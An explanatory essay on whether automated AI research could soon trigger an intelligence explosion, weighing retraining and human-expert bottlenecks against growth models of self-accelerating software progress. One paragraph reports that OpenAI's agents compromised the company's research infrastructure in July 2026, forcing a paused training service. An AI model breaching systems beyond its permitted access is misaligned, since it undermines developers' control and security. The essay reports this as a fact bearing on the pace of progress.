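# Whether an intelligence explosion can be expected soon, given that AI models must be retrained and rely on human experts

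## How AI models are improved and what an intelligence explosion means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that years of progress happen in months or less. This definition follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. The idea was a thought experiment for most of its history. It became a practical question once AI systems began to write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and once some of those companies set out to automate the research as well.

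Whether such a period could come soon depends a good deal on how companies make AI models. A model does not learn on the job as a person does. To improve it lastingly, its developer usually has to retrain it or train a successor, which takes time, chips and people.

### From research idea to released model

The models discussed here are large neural networks, programs built from layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm sets these numbers by running the network on examples and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, spent on data, specialised labour and a great deal of computation.

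Work on a new model starts with people deciding what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own laboratory, sorts AI research into six phases taken from the research group Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Deciding requires judgement and hardly any computing power, and at OpenAI people still set the priorities and choose which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts only a few great ideas in recent AI history, among them the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models. It describes the work between them as a routine of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

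Researchers then test an idea on small models, because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. Writing the tests takes labour, and AI coding tools increasingly do that work. Running them takes experiment compute, the computation used to test ideas, which competes with the final model's training for the same chips. A result from a small model is useful only if it also holds for large ones. Researchers can extrapolate some results from very small scales, but Chan and colleagues warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the most advanced models. A promising idea may therefore need several larger trials before researchers use it in the final training run.

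Meanwhile, other staff prepare the training material. The first stage of training uses mostly text from the internet. Later stages use demonstrations written by human experts and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring where a model practises and receives a reward for success. People also devise these tasks and check that the scoring rewards the right thing. Part of this work also uses chips, because existing models can generate synthetic training data.

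Pre-training is the long computation in which the network learns to predict text, piece by piece, from an enormous body of it. This gives the network broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Engineers have to watch for bugs and failing machines throughout, but hiring more engineers does little to shorten a run that has already begun. More chips or a more efficient method would shorten it.

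Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people want to use. OpenAI made the first ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation. Much post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. This requires chips to run the attempts and human ingenuity to design the problems and scoring programs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer initial training. This shift affects how fast models can improve, because developers can repeat post-training on the same pre-trained model without paying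 for the long initial training again.

Testing runs alongside training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and check its behaviour, and how long this takes depends partly on what they find. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities forced the company to move that work into more secure facilities, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. Other models used most of the computing power this freed. These delays happened because the company was deciding what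 was safe to run, not because it lacked chips or ideas.

Release is the last step, but a developer can use a model in its own research well before releasing it to customers. This internal use is what matters for an intelligence explosion. OpenAI also says that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest. A tool that speeds up coding tenfold therefore does not make models improve ten times faster.

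### Fixed weights

After training, the developer normally freezes the model's weights, so conversations with users do not change them. If a model works out a trick in one conversation, the trick carries over to later ones only if a surrounding program saves a note about it and supplies that note as text.

Such surrounding programs, known as scaffolding, can help considerably, as can letting the model compute for longer before it answers. Both improve results without changing the model's weights. If an AI system discovers a better training algorithm, however, its own abilities do not improve until someone runs training again. If it finds a way to run the existing model with less computation, the developer can apply the method quickly and run more copies on the same chips. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI could improve comes from this distinction between improvements that need a training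 run and those that do not.

### Software progress and effective compute

Developers can improve AI in two ways, by using more computation or by improving the software. They can get more computation by spending more on chips or by waiting for better ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "software" to mean nearly everything except the hardware: network designs, training algorithms, data, scaffolding and small efficiency tweaks.

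Software progress is easiest to measure as efficiency, meaning how much less computation it takes to reach the same capability. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half every 16 months. For language models, Forethought cites an estimated halving time of about eight months, with wide uncertainty. New abilities, such as holding a conversation, are much harder to measure because there is no obvious way to express them as an amount of computation. Forethought thinks these gains may have mattered more than efficiency.

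Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from software. If methods become three times as efficient, a company can do with its existing chips what would earlier have required three times as many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, puts the yearly growth factors at about 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year. Without growth in chips, only the factor of 3 remains. A software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms and data on a roughly fixed stock of chips, would have to exceed roughly that pace many times over.

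### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

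Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a reprinted essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes both statements. The date was wrong, but Good's argument does not depend on it. However, the argument does not explain why each machine should be much better than the last, or should arrive sooner. If every generation takes as long as the one before and adds a smaller improvement, machines keep improving without an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's claim as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking, which is closer to how economists now treat it.

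Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the later phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky in 2001. Ord uses it for any loop in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon stop. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is happening. The broad meaning is more useful for questions of speed because it leaves open whether the loop accelerates. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, also separates improvement from acceleration, since gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

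### Three kinds of faster progress

People who say that AI will speed up AI research may mean any of three things.

The mildest is a speedup by a constant factor. For example, if good tools let researchers work three times as fast, progress becomes three times as fast and stays that way. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software. Ordinary exponential growth follows $dA/dt = kA$, and the tools replace $k$ with $3k$, so growth is still exponential.

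A stronger claim is that the growth rate keeps rising, because better AI does more and better research. Each doubling of $A$ then takes less time than the previous one. Ord gives the example $dA/dt = A\log A$, whose solution is a double exponential, $A_0^{e^t}$. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at all times.

The strongest version of the claim is that growth follows an equation such as $dA/dt = kA^2$, whose solution is $A(t) = A_0/(1 - kA_0t)$. The denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(kA_0)$, so $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time. This is called hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call the point where $A$ becomes infinite a singularity.

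Some invented numbers show how the patterns compare. Suppose that software efficiency now doubles every twelve months.

| Pattern | Successive doublings (months) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | 120 months | 240 months | never |
| Constant factor of 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, … | 40 months | 80 months | never |
| Rising growth rate | 12, 6, 4, 3, … | 35 months | 43 months | never |
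| Singularity | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | just under 24 months | just under 24 months | 24 months |

A burst of fast progress is weak evidence about which pattern is under way. The rising growth rate and the singularity are identical for the first two doublings, and the plain threefold speed-up stays ahead of the rising growth rate until the ninth doubling.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI capability will literally become infinite. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with a technological singularity, thought that dynamics leading to a mathematical one were unlikely. Chan and colleagues argue that growth is limited because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. Ord adds that a mathematical singularity would require the time for one turn of the improvement loop to shrink towards zero. Genewein and colleagues point out that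 growth curves in finite systems eventually flatten into an S shape. The equations may still describe the steep part of the curve well, and that part could cover an enormous range of capability.

An intelligence explosion, meaning years of progress in months, does not require infinite progress or even a rising growth rate. If progress became ten times faster and stayed at that speed for a year, that year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. A constant speedup of 1.5 times would bring only a year and a half's worth.

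### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can help improve AI through several feedback loops, which run at different speeds. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data or training methods, and the resulting models are used to find further improvements. In the chip-design loop, AI systems design better chips that existing factories can make. In the chip-production loop, they improve the manufacturing processes or, eventually, the robots that build and run the factories.

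Ord retells an early model of explosive growth in hardware from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speeds double every two years and AI systems do all the work needed to keep this going. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the total time converges on four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion fails because making a new generation of chips still takes equipment, capital and construction, however fast the designers think.

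Chan and colleagues observe that developers can redeploy an improved AI system into research almost immediately, whereas hardware gains typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Copying a better program onto existing chips takes very little time, so the software loop could run fastest, and most recent work concentrates on it for that reason. Physical limits still apply, since experiments and training runs occupy chips for days or months. Hardware would also keep improving in the meantime. Forethought holds it constant to isolate the effect of software, and notes that growth in the supply of chips would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

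### What "soon" means

In this dispute, "soon" means within a few years of late 2026. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation of AI research in that period. They also want policymakers to take seriously even full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all AI research without human researchers. OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This goal is not a forecast, and a supervised AI researcher may fall well short of full automation.

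The question is then when AI research could be fully automated and how fast progress would be afterwards. That speed depends largely on whether improvements come quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. The date of automation doesn't settle the speed. Full automation might arrive by 2029 but only double the pace of progress, because training runs and scarce chips cause delays, or it might take until the 2040s and then lead to very abrupt progress. An intelligence explosion soon, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, requires both early automation and fast progress afterwards, unless partial automation turns out to be enough.

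## The case against: every gain needs a training run and human experts

Many people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will come soon start from how companies build models. Put as premises, their argument runs as follows:

1. Models do not learn lastingly from use.
2. Each lasting gain therefore needs a new training run, which takes months and occupies scarce chips.
3. Each run needs data, practice environments and research judgement from human experts.
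4. These inputs do not speed up in step with the abilities of AI models.

If all four premises hold, training runs and people determine how fast AI improves, however capable the models become. The first two premises describe current practice fairly well, although developers can repeat post-training without repeating the long initial run, and can get some gains without any training. Sceptics have written far more about the human inputs, and most of the disagreement is about them.

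### Whether AI can take over research judgement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the Tülu 3 language models, made an early version of the argument in his April 2025 Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert thought this could happen only if the main obstacles to research were inefficient computation and the difficulty of writing code. In his experience, much of the work is messier. Researchers look through data, form hunches and sometimes commit an expensive training run to one. While building Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small synthetic dataset meant to teach instruction following also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score. The example only partly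 supports his argument, because agents that run many cheap trials should also have more lucky finds.

He also warned against reading too much into rapidly rising benchmark scores. Companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and pay up to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to the test questions. He argued that models get better at what researchers focus on and seldom at anything else. If so, every new skill requires more human work.

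By March 2026 coding agents were much better, and Lambert was calling his view "lossy self-improvement". In the Interconnects article of that name, he accepted that agents could do well at lowering a model's test loss, its error in predicting text it has not seen. But a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. A developer has to improve many skills at once without damaging others, and Lambert said that over 90 per cent of the challenge of good post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He recalled that AutoML, a set of methods for searching automatically for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers any time soon.

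In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Progress on such tasks need not carry over to choosing research questions or judging results. He cites an experiment from summer 2026 that tested this by giving AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design, run and evaluate experiments without seeing the papers, and human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed at nearly everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept going with approaches that plainly were not working. The experiment is good evidence about models working alone on open questions, but weaker evidence about a company whose staff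 choose the questions and leave the rest to agents.

AI research may also be easier to check than these sceptics suppose. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that nobody can improve on a metric without first defining it, and that most of the work lies in turning vague aims into measures a model cannot game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text, the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or the number of open mathematical problems it solves. These measures can show that a change helped, but they are less useful for deciding which change to try, and Lambert distrusts loss in particular as a guide to usefulness.

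Events in mathematics favour Patel. In 2025 Lambert saw no sign that language models would surpass people as the program AlphaGo had in the narrow domain of the board game Go. About a year and a half later, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Patel's comparison with 2023, when models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Lambert now regards mathematics as an exception and thinks that current methods generalise much less well to hard problems whose answers can be only partly checked. It is therefore unclear whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like the research questions on which the agents failed.

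### Whether more agents make up for slow people

A company can run thousands of copies of a model, so numbers might compensate for weak judgement. Lambert doubts that they will. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, he observed, but only some people get more out of thirty or forty, and few could think of three or four hundred tasks a day. He explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If work that used to take a share $p$ of the time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

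$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If agents took over work that used to fill 80 per cent of a project's time and did it ten times faster, the whole project would go about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 5 times faster, because the remaining 20 per cent would take as long as before.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's figures. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Tokens measure activity, not useful work, and a count of experiments does not show whether the experiments got better. Still, experiments grew far less than AI activity, so a shortage of AI labour was probably not what limited them. A shortage of chips for running them is one likely reason.

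Naam also argues that extra agents help mainly with speed. In the experiments he reviews, more agents solve many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. According to Lambert and Salvaggio, this is because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to propose similar ideas. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes break down into noise. The comparison fits agents that only read one another's output better than agents that keep learning from experiments which ideas fail. Mathematics is again a problem for the sceptics' case, since the introduction to Naam's essay notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with the Navier–Stokes solution.

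### From slower progress to no explosion

Some people who accept these frictions make the strong claim that no intelligence explosion can happen while humans remain involved in AI research. Others make the more moderate claim that AI speeds up AI research, but friction keeps the gains from compounding.

The classic statement of the strong version is "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system of body, tools and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little, much as a faster conveyor belt does not make a factory produce more. If one part of a system improves itself, he wrote, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI over centuries, but thought such an AI could no more build something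 greater than itself than a single person can. His argument goes beyond the four premises because it would rule out an explosion even after full automation.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that bottlenecks exist, and guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. But he rejected the step from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows things down a lot". His main example was AlphaGo Zero, which played Go against itself for three days and surpassed all human knowledge of the game. He added that people and other clever agents work around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing.

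Lambert responds to the Go example that the game was the program's entire world. Nothing as simple as the rules of Go determines whether a language model is good. Yudkowsky also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of players, who coordinated their moves online under the lead of four chess masters. He uses it to show that one better mind can beat a great deal of collective effort. The game also supports Naam, since thousands of weaker players did not add up to a stronger one.

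Among recent sceptics, Salvaggio comes close to the strong version. He asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and cites a technical paper according to which every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgement. If people still supply those signals, the whole laboratory is improving, staff included, and the model is only one part of it. He calls a loop with enough variety in its inputs difficult but not impossible, so he objects to expecting one soon. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further. She calls it baseless to say that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than us. Her colleague Olle Häggström replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that, by the same reasoning, nobody could predict any invention without already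 knowing how to make it. He is right, but his reply gives no reason to expect an explosion.

Lambert holds the moderate version of this view. He says an explosion requires models to keep improving themselves, with each round bringing bigger gains than the last and no friction building up along the way. He agrees that models now play a central part in building their successors, but expects friction to prevent this, so that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential. He relies partly on the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, Lambert quotes a finding that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900, which is a poor guide to AI.

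By September 2026 he had conceded more. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) expects researchers to design and test experiments ten times faster soon, but to improve much less at forming hypotheses and understanding results. Foundational breakthroughs that take imagination would change his mind. He finds his view close to that of Richard Ngo, another writer on AI, who predicts that people expecting an explosion within a few years will be right about the direction but wrong about the facts. Ngo expects no superintelligence in the next eight years.

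Lambert's 2025 prediction that there would be no obvious acceleration now looks wrong. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. This doubling is compatible with the moderate version, since a constant factor of two does not compound. If the factor kept rising, that would be evidence against the moderate version.

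Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI systems did all the research. He argues that returns diminish, because each increase in ability speeds up research by less than the last, while further progress requires ever more chips and money. He notes that, according to Anthropic, more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace, which suggests that some of the help from AI only offsets rising difficulty. If his estimate is correct, removing the human bottlenecks, including the need for human experts, would not produce an explosion. He adds that he could well be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

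### When a slow step limits the whole loop

Even if all four premises are true today, they limit the speed of future AI progress only if nobody can shorten the slow steps, skip them or run them in parallel.

Suppose that every training run takes three months and cannot be shortened, so a company can complete at most four consecutive runs a year. Software efficiency currently grows about threefold a year, which would be a factor of about 1.3 per run. To fit ten years of progress into one, each run would have to contribute a factor of about 16. The fixed run length does not rule this out, because it limits how often a company can train, not how much it learns between runs. But it would be very hard, because every three months researchers or agents would have to find enough new ideas, and test them on small models, to make the next large model 16 times more efficient.

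A fixed delay rules out a mathematical singularity, but an intelligence explosion does not require one. Ord shows that a singularity requires the generation time (the time for one turn of the loop) to shrink towards zero, and a fixed delay prevents this.

Delays that lengthen every step by the same proportion do even less to prevent acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes this point about data. Once AI passes human level, it has no better human examples to learn from, so every step might take 50 per cent longer. But if successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, they would now take 18, 9 and 4.5, and progress would still accelerate. Adding a fixed three months to each step would instead give 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later step could be shorter than 3. The bottleneck argument therefore works only if delays stay roughly as long,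 or get longer, as AI improves.

Developers can achieve some gains without a training run, such as those from scaffolding or longer computation. Lambert warns against attributing the results of running thousands of agents to self-improvement, because they come largely from having more chips. The distinction is fair, but such gains can still speed up research.

Much of the work can also happen during training. Staff and agents can prepare data for the next model while the current one trains. Only tasks that depend on the finished model, such as finding out where it fails, have to wait.

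Companies decide how much of the human delay to keep. In 2025 Lambert thought it unlikely that they would give AI researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of chips. He also argued that companies would put far more of their chips into research if it had a strong feedback effect on revenue, and pointed out that Meta had used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3. That inference is weaker now. By September 2026, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, automating AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. The introduction to Naam's September essay reports his remark.

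### The fact on which each premise turns

The premise that models do not learn lastingly from use will stop being true once developers can safely keep training a model while customers use it. Lambert is confident that they will manage this, and in 2025 he thought it was probably already feasible. He saw release and control as the main difficulty, because a model that changes continually leaves no time for the usual safety training.

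How much the need for training runs slows progress depends mainly on how much improvement one run can include. If results from small models reliably predict what works in large ones, agents can collect many improvements between runs and put them all into the next. Otherwise, developers learn things from each run that they could not have learned beforehand, and the months spent waiting for it matter much more.

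The need for human experts depends on whether automatic signals can replace them in making training data and judging research. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a data company that wants to teach a model about cross-border company buyouts. The company hires a specialist to design a simulated workplace with spreadsheets and criteria for success. Agents can speed up parts of this, such as interviewing the specialist. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that some people expect data limits to slow progress considerably. Patel replies that much of the work on data is ordinary machine-learning research, which AI could take over.

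Whether human inputs keep pace with AI depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. Under Amdahl's law, a human share of 20 per cent limits the speed-up to a factor of 5, and a share of 2 per cent limits it to a factor of 50. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If that share keeps rising towards 100 per cent, people will no longer set the pace, but if it levels off because the remaining tasks need judgement that models lack, Lambert's moderate version will have been about right.

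## The case for: AI research that speeds itself up

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually base their argument on fully automated AI research, where no human work remains to limit the speedup, as it otherwise would under Amdahl's law. They argue that AI systems doing this research, unlike human researchers, become better and more numerous through their own work.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the argument in a March 2025 Forethought paper on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues restated it in September 2026, but Eth and Davidson co-wrote that paper too, so the two papers are not independent support. The later paper's other co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, so the argument now has backing well beyond the small group that developed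 it.

### From better software to more researchers

To double its number of human researchers, a company has to find and hire people who each took decades to educate. Once it has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A more efficient way of running the model allows more copies on the same chips, and a better training method makes each copy of the next model more productive. Either improvement increases the amount of research AI can do without new chips, and that added capacity is then used to find further improvements.

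Chan and colleagues think this feedback loop may differ from those in earlier technologies, such as chip design, because AI would do much more of the work. They estimate that after full automation, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, even if efficiency improved only at today's pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate relies partly on the price of running language models at a given level of ability, which has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. Some of that fall came from better hardware, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without hardware improvements.

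A larger workforce matters only if research labour makes a big difference to progress. Chan and colleagues argue that it does, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers who worked ten times more slowly. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, mention a more extreme version, in which a company has 30 times fewer researchers and each thinks 30 times more slowly. These thought experiments support an explosion less than they seem to, because an explosion depends on what happens when labour increases. If research needs both people and chips, losing most of the people can cripple a laboratory, while adding many more may help only a little because the chips run short.

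New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether research speeds up then depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, which a simple model makes precise.

### The growth model

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling $A$ lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let $R$ be cumulative research effort, the total amount of research labour that has gone into software so far. The model assumes that

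$$A = cR^r,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $r$ is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If $r$ is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency. If $r$ is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the effort.

While humans do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, AI systems do the research, and on a fixed stock of chips the amount of labour they supply is proportional to software efficiency:

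$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kA.$$

To double $A$, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the previous one. But the workforce doing it is twice as large, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}.$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If $r$ is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and each doubling takes less time than the last, while below 1 each takes more.

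The pace of progress has doubled once a doubling of software takes half as long as it did at the start. Setting $2^{n(1/r-1)}$ equal to one half gives

$$n = \frac{r}{r-1},$$

the number of times software must double before its pace doubles.

If $r = 1.25$, each software doubling needs 1.74 times as much work as the last, but twice the workforce does it, so it takes about 13 per cent less time. The pace of progress doubles every 5 software doublings. Because the durations shrink by a constant factor, an endless series of doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. If $r = 0.8$, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work as the last and takes about 19 per cent longer.

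Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The time to reach a given gain in efficiency is then as follows:

| Gain in software efficiency | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 7.3 months | 5 months | 3.9 months |
| 1,024-fold | 25 months | 10 months | 5.8 months |
| 32,768-fold | 66 months | 15 months | 6.8 months |
| About a million-fold | 164 months | 20 months | 7.2 months |

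The three cases are fairly close for the first 32-fold gain and then separate quickly. A millionfold gain takes about seven months in one case and more than thirteen years in another. With $r = 0.8$, software keeps improving, but its growth rate declines toward zero, and efficiency eventually rises only as the fourth power of time.

With $r = 1.25$, the equations give infinite efficiency after 7.7 months, but in reality $r$ would drop below 1 before then. In this model, an explosion lasts while $r$ stays above 1, and its size depends on how much improvement is possible in that time. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research, though the ranges in two of the fields include values well below 1. All of these estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing fast. Forethought concedes that $r$ might be half as large if training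 computation were held constant, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

### How fast the loop accelerates

The simple model assumes that twice as many researchers immediately make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate one another's work and compete for chips. Davidson and Houlden add a parameter $p$ for this, the number of times the pace doubles when the parallel workforce doubles overnight. Software then has to double

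$$\frac{r}{p(r-1)}$$

times before its pace doubles. Their median for $p$ is 0.3, which means that doubling the workforce makes progress only 23 per cent faster. If $r$ is 1.25, the pace now doubles after about 17 software doublings instead of 5. If $r$ is 2.5, it takes between 5 and 6. So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, and $p$ has a large influence on how quickly. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses 5 as a rough median and considers anything from 2 to more than 10 possible.

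Chan and colleagues work out a faster case. They use a standard equation from the economics of innovation,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $E$ is the amount of research labour, $\lambda$ measures the benefit of adding more of it, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In this notation $r = \lambda/\beta$. After full automation $E$ is proportional to $A$, so each software doubling multiplies the pace by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. The averages of the estimates they use are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which means that each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

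That result depends heavily on the value of $\lambda$. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they never got in each other's way. Ord, describing the same equation, takes $\lambda$ to be at most 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months, and with Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.3 it takes about six years. However, the calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the recent pace of progress, and the arrival of millions of AI researchers would probably speed it up immediately.

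It is also unclear what $A$ should measure. If all the gains come from running a model more cheaply, the link to labour is simple, because halving the cost per copy doubles the number of copies. If the gains come from more capable models, $A$ depends on how many extra copies a given improvement in ability is worth. Davidson and Houlden count a capability improvement as a doubling if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to capability gains, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption may understate the increase in labour, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might never replace one genius.

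Ord suggests calling the version in which AI researchers only become cheaper to copy an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also make its AI researchers more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture. This is reasonable for the abstract model but less so for the numbers people put into it, because the existing estimates of $r$ measure the efficiency of training, and nobody knows whether gains in the efficiency of running models follow the same pattern.

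### Hardware overhang

People who expect full automation to begin quickly argue that companies will already have enough chips to use a new AI researcher widely. They call this a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power large enough that new software can be used immediately and at scale. If a company had to build new data centres first, full automation would begin slowly.

In the older sense of "overhang", chips improve for years while software makes poor use of them, until a discovery unlocks abilities the hardware could already have supported. The human brain gives some idea of how large such an overhang might be. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations ($10^{15}$ a second for about thirty years), and assume that the first AI system able to automate AI research will take $10^{28}$ operations to train. If someone found a learning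 method as efficient as the brain's, the same training would need one ten-thousandth of the computation. A company could use the computation saved to train a far more capable model without buying more chips. These figures are very uncertain, and Davidson and Houlden's range for the gap runs from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

Such discoveries can also depend on earlier hardware growth. Chan and colleagues note that the Transformer brings large gains when training computation is plentiful and relatively small ones when it is scarce. Researchers with only small machines would have had less reason to adopt it.

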